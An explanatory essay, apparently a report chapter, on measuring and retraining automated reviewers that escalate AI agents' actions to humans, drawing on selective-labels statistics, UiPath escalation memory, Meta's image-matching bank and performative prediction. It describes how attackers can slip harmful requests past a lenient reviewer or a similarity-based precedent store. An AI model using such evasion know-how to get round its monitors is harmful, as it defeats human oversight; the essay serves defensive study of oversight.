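Every kind of request must also have some chance of a ruling, a condition called overlap. Fixed thresholds violate this condition because requests that score between them always get a ruling and all others never do. Each of the 500 rulings therefore has a weight of 1, and weighting changes nothing. Even if every ruling were correct, the formula would give 100/10,000, or 1%. A common variant divides by the total weight instead of n and gives 100/500, or 20%. The true rate is 3% overall and 0.43% among approvals. Reweighting the rulings cannot correct these estimates,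 because none of the rulings concerns an approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap, where every kind of case has some chance of a label, rarely holds under selective labels, because people never seek a label for the cases they find easy. Chang and Wiens add that threshold-based testing rules leave little overlap even where some remains. If only one in 1,000 requests of some kind gets a ruling, weighting makes that ruling count for 1,000, and a single mistake can ruin the estimate. Chang and Wiens's method does not use such weights, but it too learns nothing about cases that have no chance of a label.

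Without overlap, an operator can calculate only a range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, reach this conclusion for the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. They obtain an exact answer if selection depends only on recorded features and overlap holds strictly, but a set of possible answers if selection can depend on anything.

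In the invented example, the range is too wide to be useful. With 500 correct rulings and no assumptions about the other 9,500 requests, anywhere from 1% to 96% of all requests could be harmful. The operator might reasonably assume that approved requests are no more dangerous on average than escalated ones. Under that assumption, there could be at most 1,860 harmful approvals, while the actual number is 40.

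### Disputes that reach trial

An operator might still hope to use the denial rate on escalated requests as a rough measure of the reviewer's performance. Legal scholars have long argued about a similar statistic, the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not representative of all disputes. If both sides can see who would win, they usually settle to avoid the cost of a trial. They tend to go to court when the case is so close to the legal standard that they disagree about the outcome. If the courts then adopt a rule that favours plaintiffs, claims that have become clearly strong will settle, and the trials will be about cases near the new standard. Plaintiffs' win rate might therefore hardly change even if the law changes a lot. Priest and Klein predicted that, under certain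 conditions, the rate would tend towards 50% whatever the law was.

In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), Klerman and Lee conclude that litigated cases are unrepresentative of all disputes under nearly all models of litigation, and that a large body of evidence supports this. They also conclude that most models other than Priest and Klein's don't support the prediction that plaintiffs' win rate at trial tends toward 50%. Their earlier paper, *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), argued that selection is only partial, so win rates can still support some conclusions about the law.

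The denial rate has the same weakness in a system that escalates doubtful cases. Suppose attackers find a trick that raises harmful approvals from 40 to 80. The escalated requests are the same as before, so people still deny 24% of them. The rate would also stay at 24% if the reviewer improved and harmful approvals fell to 10. A sudden jump in the denial rate would be a sign that something had changed, but a steady rate is no evidence that the approvals are safe.

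Settlements are also better evidence about easy cases than a reviewer's approvals are. A dispute settles only if two opposing parties with something to lose both agree. The reviewer decides alone, so a request can look easy only because the reviewer misunderstood it.

### Checking approvals at random

The most direct way to restore overlap is to have people check a random sample of approvals. In the example, 40 of 9,300 approvals are harmful. A random audit of 93 approvals would find 0.4 harmful ones on average, with a 67% chance of finding none. If it found none, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.2% of all approvals were harmful, which could still be nearly 300.

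An audit of 930 approvals, a tenth of the total, would find 4 harmful ones on average, with only a 1.5% chance of finding none. Finding 4 would give an estimate of about 40 among all the approvals, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 100. The audit would also nearly triple the number of requests people have to review, from 500 to 1,430.

Mistaken rulings matter much more in an audit than among escalated requests, because so few of the audited requests are harmful. The careful person denied 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, she would deny about 3 of the 4 harmful approvals in the audit and 93 of the 926 harmless ones. An operator who multiplied her 96 denials by ten would estimate 960 harmful approvals instead of 40. She would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests, but even if she denied only 1% of the harmless ones,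 about 9 of her 12 denials would be wrong. A second, more careful check of the requests she denied would remove most of these errors and add only about a tenth to the work.

The operator could also audit some approvals more heavily than others. Suppose 2,300 approvals scored fairly close to the lower threshold and contain 30 of the harmful requests, while the other 7,000 contain 10. Checking 700 of the higher-scoring group and 230 of the rest would find about 9 harmful requests, compared with 4 from an even audit of the same size. But it would not make the estimate of the total more precise. Each harmful request found in the lower-scoring group would count for about 30, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate a lot. The typical error is about 19 harmful requests in either direction for both audits. A concentrated audit is therefore better for finding examples to learn from, but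 an even audit is simpler and measures the harm that gets through just as well.

### Paying to learn

At the costs used earlier, the audit of 930 approvals costs 930 in reviews and immediately saves only 400, by stopping 4 harmful requests. Its value lies mainly in what the operator learns about later requests.

Theorists study this trade-off as "apple tasting". *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) traces the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000). In it, a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it, so if she rejects a good apple, she never discovers the mistake. Similarly, a reviewer can find out what a person would rule only by escalating the case, except that escalation takes the same amount of the person's time whether or not the request turns out to be harmful.

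Suppose the learner has a set of possible rules for judging apples, one of which is always right, and she must judge the apples in the order they come. Depending on how varied the rules are, the number of mistakes she can't avoid over T apples stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. When mistakes grow like √T, a hundred times as many apples lead to only about ten times as many mistakes, so the error rate keeps falling. To achieve this, she may have to eat some apples she expects to be bad.

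Devale and colleagues study a learner who can also choose which apple to judge next. For some sets of rules, the number of mistakes she makes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. An operator with a log of past approvals can similarly choose the most informative ones to check.

How long it is worth exploring depends on how much the future matters. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, who cannot tell applicants apart and learns whether someone repays only by making the loan. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy is to lend until the repayment record falls below a cut-off, which becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and then stop for good. The lender may stop because of bad luck and never learn that lending was worthwhile. If the lender cares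 only about the average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of lending, however bad the record is.

Wei also describes a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that labels collected under a fixed threshold can prevent later policies from ever reaching the best one, and that collecting labels with some randomness makes it possible to learn the best policy. An operator who plans to train each new reviewer on data from the previous one therefore has more reason to run random checks than an operator who will soon discard the reviewer and its data.

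### Exploration in content moderation

Exploration takes human reviewers' time away from ordinary review. According to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), Facebook had about 15,000 human reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or one for every four million posts.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, posts belong to types, such as posts that contain a particular sensitive word. The AI has only a post's type to go on, while a human reviewer can see how harmful the post is. Posts sent for review wait in a queue. If the distribution of harm within each type were known, the AI would send a post to the queue whenever the expected loss from deciding on the post without review exceeded the expected loss from delaying the review of other posts.

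When the AI has to learn these distributions, a common approach is to assume the largest loss consistent with the data so far. Types with little data then look risky and get more reviews. Lykouris and Weng show that this approach can fail because it accounts only for the benefit of reviewing the current post. A review may not be worth the delay for that post alone, but it could reveal that the AI has been wrongly keeping or removing every post of that type.

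Their algorithm therefore also estimates how much the AI might be losing by misclassifying a whole type. If the possible loss is large enough, a post of that type goes into a separate queue that has priority over the ordinary one. That queue holds at most one post at a time, which limits how much of the reviewers' capacity goes to learning. The average loss due to learning shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T periods.

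Auditing approvals by type can find missed harms much faster than a uniform audit if the harms are concentrated in particular types. Suppose 32 of the 40 harmful approvals are among 400 setup scripts that the reviewer considers safe. A uniform audit of 93 approvals would include about four setup scripts, probably none of them harmful. Checking 40 setup scripts would find about three harmful ones. That would be enough to suggest that the operator should escalate setup scripts, because at a harm rate of 8%, approving one has eight times the expected loss of reviewing it.

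If the 40 harmful requests are instead spread evenly over all types, every type has a harm rate of 0.43%, and there is no riskier type to discover. That rate is below the 1% at which review becomes worthwhile, so approving all 9,300 requests is the best policy by that standard, even though it lets 40 harmful ones through.

Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviews reveal the truth. The tired person described earlier denied only 14% of harmful requests, so if she checked the 40 setup scripts, she would most likely approve all three harmful ones, and exploration would then reinforce the automated reviewer's mistake.

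### Comparing reviewers that escalate differently

An operator can sometimes learn about unlabelled cases without deliberate exploration, because different decision-makers would have treated them differently. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare a model with judges, in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800 of another 1,000. The model picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, and the researchers count how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court. If 60 did, compared with 80 of the 800 the stricter judge released, the model made better choices at the same release rate. The comparison is fair if the court assigns cases to judges at random, so that both see similar defendants.

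Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment and set out the conditions this requires. The decision-makers must differ in how often they produce a label. Among cases that look alike in the data, assignment must be unrelated to the correct answer and to any unrecorded factors that affect that answer. The choice of decision-maker may affect whether a label is recorded, but not what the label is. Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label.

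With escalation, the automated reviewer determines whether a label exists, as the judge does in bail decisions, so comparing several human moderators would not help. The operator would need to use several automated reviewers, or one with different thresholds, and assign requests to them at random.

Suppose one version escalates 5% of requests, as in the invented example, and a stricter version escalates 10%. Each gets 10,000 similar requests, and all the rulings are correct. The first version produces 500 rulings, 100 of them on harmful requests. The second produces 1,000 rulings, 120 of them on harmful requests. For two decision-makers, Chen and colleagues' formula divides the difference in harmful rulings per request by the difference in rulings per request:

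(1.2% − 1.0%) / (10% − 5%) = 4%.

This is the rate of harm among the extra 500 requests that only the stricter version escalates. To treat it as the rate for all requests, the operator must assume that how much switching versions changes a request's chance of escalation is unrelated to the request's chance of being harmful. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong for many uses, and they derive ranges of possible values for when it fails.

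The 4% harm rate among the extra 500 requests doesn't hold for all approvals, because the stricter version escalates the ones that look most dangerous. If the operator applied that rate to all 9,300 of the first version's approvals, she would expect 372 harmful ones instead of 40. The comparison is still useful for setting the threshold. At a harm rate of 4%, the extra 500 requests are worth reviewing, and doing so catches 20 of the 40 missed harms. The other 20 are among the 8,800 requests that both versions approve, so humans never rule on them.

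## Reusing past rulings as precedents

An operator can reuse rulings without training a model on them. The simplest method is to store each ruling and apply it when a similar case comes up, as OpenClaw does when a person answers "allow-always". People then don't have to answer the same question twice. But reuse can go wrong if the ruling was mistaken or the new case differs from the old one.

### UiPath's escalation memory

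UiPath makes software that automates office work. According to UiPath's *Escalations*, a developer can specify when an agent should escalate a decision and who receives it, such as a named employee or the member of a team with the fewest open tasks. UiPath's *Agent memory* describes a feature, still in preview, that lets the agent reuse the answers:

1. A person resolves an escalation, and the system stores the case's inputs, the outcome the person chose and the person's comment.
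2. When the agent is about to raise the same escalation again, it first searches the store for comparable cases.
3. If the closest match clears a similarity threshold, the agent applies the stored outcome and carries on without asking anyone.
4. If nothing clears the threshold, the case goes to a person, whose ruling joins the store.

In machine learning, this is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier that can decline to answer. Suppose the store holds cases x₁ to xₙ with outcomes y₁ to yₙ, and s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between a new case x and a stored case xᵢ. The system finds the stored case with the highest similarity and compares that similarity with a threshold τ:

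decision = yᵢ if s(x, xᵢ) ≥ τ, otherwise escalate.

Every new ruling changes the classifier, just as a new training example would, although no model weights change. The classifier's examples are all escalated cases. That matters less here than in retraining, because the agent consults the store only for cases it would otherwise escalate, but it matters more in OpenClaw, where the system checks the list of approvals before the reviewer sees a command.

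Reusing a ruling repeats any mistake in it. The careful person in the invented example approved 20% of harmful requests. Suppose the same harmful request arrives 50 times and her mistakes on it are random. If she ruled afresh each time, she would approve it about 10 times. With escalation memory, there is a 20% chance that she approves it the first time and the agent then approves the other 49, and an 80% chance that it is never approved. The average is still 10 approvals, but the outcome now depends entirely on her first ruling. If that ruling is a mistaken approval, she also never makes the roughly 40 later denials that would have exposed it.

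Following the majority of several rulings would be safer than following one. If the rulings are independent, the chance of a wrong precedent for this request falls from 20% with one ruling to about 10% with three and about 6% with five. UiPath's agent uses only the closest stored case, no matter how many others resemble the new one.

### When two requests only look alike

A correct ruling can still lead to a wrong decision if the system applies it to the wrong case. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers and escalates any request to change a supplier's bank details. An employee approved one such request because a colleague had phoned the supplier on the number in the company's records. A second request then arrives. As UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* explains, each input has a weight that sets its share of the match. If the total score is a weighted average, the comparison might look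 like this:

| Input | Weight | Stored case | New case | Similarity |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Supplier | 50% | Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper | 1.00 |
| Type of change | 20% | New bank account | New bank account | 1.00 |
| Amount due | 20% | £4,800 | £4,950 | 0.97 |
| Note | 10% | Confirmed by phone, number on file | Confirmed by reply to the email | 0.80 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the agent approves the change. But a fraudster who sent the original email could also have sent the reply, so no one has really verified the second request. The deciding fact is in the note, which counts for only a tenth of the score. Even if the two notes had nothing in common, the score would be 0.89 and the agent would still approve the change.

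These weights match UiPath's advice for a related feature, which is to give more weight to inputs that define the case, such as a customer ID, and less to those that vary freely, such as a free-text note. That makes sense for finding cases about the same customer, but exceptions and warnings often appear in the notes. The employee's comment might also have explained that the phone call made the change acceptable, but UiPath describes the agent applying the stored outcome, not checking whether the reason for it still holds.

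Research on semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, gives some idea of how common false matches are. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of asking how to pause a subscription and asking how to cancel one. The questions look very similar but need different answers. In tests on about 210,000 requests from two benchmarks, a loose similarity threshold led to wrong answers on 11–34% of requests. Those rates overstate the errors, because a human check found that the benchmarks had marked some correct matches as wrong.

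Xin and Abouelseoud then added a second check for borderline matches, with another model reading the new question and the stored answer to judge whether the answer fitted. With a perfect checker, the cache could have answered 20 to 28 percentage points more of the requests at the same error rate. A ready-made model gained at most about 3 points on one benchmark and did worse than the plain threshold on the other. After training on labelled matches from the same data, the checker beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested across three datasets. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the share of matches that were correct drifted, and training made the checker worse.

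A similar checker for escalation memory would test whether the reason for a stored ruling applies to the new request. It would probably also need training on labelled pairs of cases, so people would have to review some matches before the operator could rely on it.

### Past rulings as worked examples

The operator can put several past rulings in the reviewer's prompt and let the reviewer decide, instead of applying a stored outcome directly. UiPath's agents have a second kind of memory that works roughly this way, retrieving a set number of similar past cases as examples. A reviewer that reads both notes in the bank-details example might detect that one confirmation came by phone and the other by email. However, the mix of approvals and denials among the examples can influence the reviewer's decision.

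In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this with a language model that judged answers to questions about short videos. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. Its prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts, and the researchers changed only the set of examples. For 200 answers from each of two datasets, they compared the judge's verdicts with those of two human annotators. Another model settled disagreements between the annotators.

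| Dataset | Examples marked "accept" | Judge accepted | Humans accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.0%, 55.5% | 56.5% | 33, 40 | 36, 42 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (two sets) | 61.5%, 66.0% | 63.5% | 35, 32 | 39, 27 |
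| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

The judge became much more lenient when three of the four examples were acceptances, but three rejections out of four did not make it similarly stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so the acceptances reinforced that tendency, while the rejections would first have had to overcome it. They did not test this explanation directly.

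The change was also hard to detect from the judge's overall agreement with people. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge matched the human verdict on 63.5% of answers, compared with 59% to 68.5% when the judge was given other sets of examples. The lenient judge wrongly accepted far more answers but wrongly rejected far fewer, so its total number of errors hardly changed. That shift would be serious in a reviewer of agents' actions, because allowing a harmful action is much worse than blocking a harmless one.

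The experiment tested one small judge model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with only one set of examples skewed towards acceptance. That set also had a different mix of question types from the others, which might explain part of the effect. In a simpler test with one example instead of four, acceptance rates were also higher, by 5 to 7 points, when the example was an acceptance. But larger models may be less easily swayed, and nobody has shown the same effect with rulings on agents' actions.

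Still, a store of rulings could easily have a similar skew. In the invented example, the careful person approved 380 of 500 requests, or 76%. If the operator drew four of her rulings at random, at least three would be approvals about three quarters of the time. The tired person approved 95%, so four rulings drawn from that person's record would all be approvals about 81% of the time. Choosing examples by similarity should help somewhat, because requests that resemble past denials will retrieve more denials.

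Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples. An operator could retrieve the two closest approvals and the two closest denials, which would also show the reviewer how they differ. But people accepted around 60% of the answers in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether balanced examples would work as well when 80% or 99% of requests are harmless. Balancing also doesn't correct wrong rulings. If a person approved a dangerous script, that approval is a bad example no matter how many denials accompany it.

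Mistakes can also spread if the operator stores the reviewer's own verdicts as further examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this in agents that keep records of their past work. An agent uses a wrong record as an example, makes another mistake, and stores the result for later tasks. UiPath's escalation memory avoids this by storing resolutions that people made.

### The Colombian police cartoon

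A moderation case at Meta shows what can happen when a stored ruling is wrong. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia that followed a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that people have already judged.

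The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a human reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank of content about criminal organisations. Meta's software then automatically removed identical copies. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%), but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta rejected the appeal of the user whose case reached the Board, citing its rule against incitement to violence, but later accepted that the cartoon broke neither that rule nor its rule on criminal organisations.

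Meta had safeguards against this. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, and an alert was supposed to warn staff when many appeals against a banked image succeeded. The alert reached an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's post, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image. Meta took it out of the bank and restored the remaining posts only after the Board selected the case. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

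The software matched copies of the same image, as intended, but the original ruling was wrong, so the bank caused a large number of mistaken removals. Without the bank, a reviewer who misjudged the cartoon would have removed one post.

The 210 successful appeals also show that keeping newer rulings out of a system that already acts on an old one can preserve a mistake. Each was a human decision that contradicted the one in the bank. Meta used them to restore individual posts but not to correct the bank, so the software kept removing the cartoon.

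Far fewer appeals would have revealed the problem. Suppose an operator reviews a stored denial whenever at least five of its first ten appeals succeed. If the denial was correct and people wrongly overturned it 10% of the time, it would trigger a review less than 0.2% of the time. A wrong denial that people overturned 98% of the time would almost certainly trigger one.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against a group of stored items so that people can review them again. The pause takes effect after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the circuit breaker. The Board had also recommended that Meta publish error rates for its banks of stored items, but the company declined, arguing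 that the rates would give an incomplete picture of its enforcement.

Appeals are much less useful for finding wrong approvals. People whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, but a fraudster whose bank details an agent has accepted does not. The company may learn of the mistake only when the real supplier asks for its money. In UiPath's design, no person sees a case that matches a stored approval, so no later ruling can contradict that approval. An operator could send a random tenth of matched cases to a person. If that person denied 80% of harmful requests, a stored approval for a harmful kind of request would get its first denial after about 12 uses on average.

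### Writing rules from single cases

A person's ruling can also lead someone to write a general rule for the reviewer. Common-law judges make rules in much this way when they decide a dispute and give reasons that later courts are expected to follow. The traditional view is that a real dispute helps judges see what a rule would do in practice, but Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that it often misleads them.

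A rule covers many future cases, but the judge who makes it sees only one of them. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how typical a vivid or recent event is. The judge must also decide the present case, so she will be drawn to a rule that gives the right result in it, even if the rule works badly elsewhere. Schauer's examples include a 1999 US Supreme Court decision on expert testimony. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing defect, although the tyre was bald and had several bad repairs. The Court adopted a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how common they were.

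Operators can make the same mistake after an incident. Suppose a database script deletes customer records, and the operator tells the reviewer to block all such scripts. If only 1 in 200 is harmful, blocking 200 scripts costs 995 in wrongly blocked work at the costs used earlier, while approving them all would cost 100.

Defenders of the common law reply that later cases correct bad rules, but Schauer doubts that this happens reliably. Since clear disputes usually settle, the cases that might show a rule is wrong often never reach a court. Courts may also make the opposite mistake and change a rule that gives the right answer 99% of the time, because they tend to see the cases in which it works badly. Similarly, an operator who blocks all database scripts will receive no rulings on them, and one who hears only complaints may loosen a good policy.

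Schauer therefore suggests that courts wait until they have seen several cases before making a general rule, and decide the early ones on narrow grounds. Claude Code similarly waits for several blocks before offering to draft a policy line. Schauer acknowledges that his examples show that single cases can distort rules, not how often they do, and that legislators also react to vivid events. An operator who writes the whole policy in advance may also imagine unrepresentative cases.

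Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply in the same journal issue, accepts much of this but thinks Schauer underrates the value of consulting precedents. A judge who reads earlier decisions considers the facts of many disputes, which makes her less likely to treat the latest one as typical. Courts can also treat a rule as tentative until it has worked in a significant number of cases, and overrule it if it causes more errors than it prevents. UiPath's escalation memory lacks the first benefit because the agent retrieves only one past case. An automated reviewer that saw several, including some with the opposite outcome, would be more like the judge Sherwin describes.

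### Equal treatment and repeal

Precedents also help the reviewer treat people equally. The careful person denies 10% of harmless requests, so two users who make the same harmless request can get different answers by chance. If the reviewer applies the first ruling to the second request, both users get the same answer. This makes the system more predictable, so programmers can learn what the reviewer will allow, which they can't do if it allows the same action six times out of ten.

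Treating cases equally can still mean deciding them all wrongly, as Meta's software did with copies of the police cartoon. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer also points out that the principle of treating like cases alike gives almost no guidance without a substantive test of likeness. In escalation memory, that test is a similarity score. The two bank-details requests are alike by that score, but a sensible policy would treat them differently because only one was independently confirmed. Equality is therefore a reason to follow a precedent only when the cases share the facts that the policy makes relevant.

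A store of past rulings can also lead to unequal treatment if some cases never enter it. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes two fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to a matching bank because of media reports about it. There were no such reports about the Indian image, and Meta did not add it until the Board asked.

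The best practical argument for precedents is that people can inspect and repeal them. In UiPath's system, an operator can read each stored ruling, then edit, disable or delete it. The operator can also enter an invented case on a test page to see whether a stored ruling would apply. Someone who tried the email-confirmed request there would discover the false match before it did the company any harm. An operator who has retrained a model on thousands of rulings can't easily remove the effect of one. But someone still has to check the precedents, and the police cartoon stayed in Meta's bank even though Meta could have removed it at any time.

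Deleting a precedent also may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that store lessons from their own work. If an agent follows a wrong lesson, it leaves records of wrong actions, and it can relearn the lesson from those records after the original is deleted. Wang and colleagues found patterns consistent with this. They propose that agents keep records of what happened, but write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The tasks were simulated chores, shopping and science experiments, so the result may not carry over to reviewing actions. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to store rulings with their evidence and reasons, but not general rules that a model has inferred from them.

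## How retraining changes the cases that come next

A reviewer retrained on human rulings escalates different requests, so the next rulings will cover different cases. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now receives. The cases can also shift because the world changes, or because agents and users adapt to the reviewer. Retraining on rulings helps the reviewer handle some of these shifts but causes others.

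When circumstances change, feeding rulings back helps only if the affected requests reach a person. Suppose programmers start using a new package manager, and the reviewer escalates 300 of the package manager's commands a month because it has never seen them. A month of rulings could teach the reviewer which commands are routine, while a reviewer that wasn't retrained would keep escalating them. But suppose criminals buy the domain of a trusted download site. Requests to download from it look the same as before, so the reviewer keeps approving them and no person rules on them.

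Feeding human rulings back into an automated reviewer changes which cases it escalates, even if the incoming requests stay the same.

Agents and users would adapt even to a reviewer that never changed. Spammers learn which words to avoid, and an agent in training may learn which requests get through. Feedback can counter this if some of the new tricks reach a person who recognises them. But if the person approves them by mistake, the reviewer learns to let similar requests through.

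### Three rounds of retraining

To isolate the shift that retraining causes, suppose that 10,000 requests arrive in each of three rounds, and that the operator retrains the reviewer on the careful person's rulings after each round. The example also assumes the following:

- Every request has a near-identical counterpart in the next round.
- After each retraining, the reviewer stops escalating the easiest 60% of the requests it escalated before, and decides each of them as the person did.
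- These easier requests are harmful less often than the ones it still escalates.
- The person always approves 20% of harmful requests and denies 10% of harmless ones.
- The reviewer's decisions on the other 9,500 requests stay the same.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests escalated | 500 | 200 | 80 |
| Harmful requests among them | 100 (20%) | 70 (35%) | 40 (50%) |
| Harmful requests the person approves | 20 | 14 | 8 |
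| Harmful requests the reviewer approves | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| Harmless requests the person denies | 40 | 13 | 4 |
| Harmless requests the reviewer denies | 40 | 67 | 76 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in every round, with 60 harmful requests going ahead and 80 harmless ones being stopped. By round three, the operator gets this result with 420 fewer reviews. If nothing else changed, retraining would be worthwhile. Products such as UiPath's escalation memory are meant to reduce escalations in this way.

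However, the operator becomes less able to find the mistakes. Suppose one of the 20 harmful requests that the person approved in round one was a setup script that uploads passwords. If the reviewer learns from that ruling, it approves the script in rounds two and three without escalating it. If it had kept escalating the script, there is a 96% chance she would have denied it at least once in those rounds, and the conflict with her first ruling would have revealed the mistake.

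New rulings also become scarcer and less typical. With 500 rulings, the operator can estimate the denial rate on escalated requests to within about 4 percentage points, but with 80 the margin is about 11. Half of the requests escalated in round three are harmful, compared with 3% of all requests. An operator who discarded the older data would be retraining on only the latest 80 rulings, which are very unrepresentative of requests overall.

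Assuming that the reviewer copies individual rulings is probably too pessimistic if the person's mistakes are random, because a real model generalises over many similar requests and could average the mistakes out. It can't average out mistakes that follow a pattern. If the tired person, who approves 86% of harmful requests, made the same kinds of mistake every time, the reviewer's own harmful approvals would rise from 40 to about 92 by round three.

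The operator couldn't detect any of this from the escalation rate. The rate falls from 5% to 0.8%, which could happen because the reviewer improved or merely because it became overconfident.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

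Let θ be the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining doesn't search for that model directly. It takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and finds the best model for those data:

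θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so its own data give the operator no reason to change it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and every 10 points added to the prediction make heads 2 points more likely. Retraining then moves the prediction from 50% to 70%, then to 74%, then to 74.8%. It settles at 75%, where the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

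The optimal prediction is about 83%, even though heads comes up only 77% of the time when that prediction is made. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error by more than the miscalibration adds. So an operator shouldn't necessarily want a performatively optimal reviewer, because it could similarly reduce its measured error by making people's rulings more predictable, for example by showing them a confident recommendation before they decide.

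Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value or less. If there is also a limit on how quickly the loss can change with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one, and the gap shrinks as ε does.

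If the reviewer's behavior changes the data too much, retraining may never settle. Suppose attackers hide harmful code in setup scripts whenever the reviewer is lenient about scripts, and switch to network requests whenever it is strict about them. If the operator trains only on the latest data, each retraining makes the reviewer strict about the method attackers just used and lenient about the other. In a similar example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

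Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any method of continual updating whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

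Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't directly apply to a reviewer built on a language model, because the loss of a large neural network doesn't curve upwards everywhere. Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't account for changes in the wider world.

### Stable but wrong

Even if retraining converged, the reviewer could still be wrong, because it would fit the rulings that result from its own use, and those rulings can be mistaken.

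Suppose people see the reviewer's recommendation before they rule, and automation bias leads them to favour it. For one kind of request, they deny 70% of requests when the reviewer recommends denial and 30% when it recommends approval. The reviewer recommends denial whenever its score is above 50%. If the score starts at 60%, people deny 70%, and retraining moves the score to 70%, where it stays. If the score starts at 40%, retraining moves it to 30%, where it stays.

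Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated to the rulings they receive, but their scores for the same requests differ by 40 points. At most one can be right about what share of the requests is harmful, and if the true rate is 5%, both are badly wrong. Collecting more rulings in the same way would only confirm each reviewer's score.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

A model can also distort its data by determining where people look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to places where they have found crime before.

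In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run mix of balls depends on the starting balls and on chance, so the system doesn't learn that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the second neighbourhood, although its fair share of patrols, in proportion to crime, would be about 52%.

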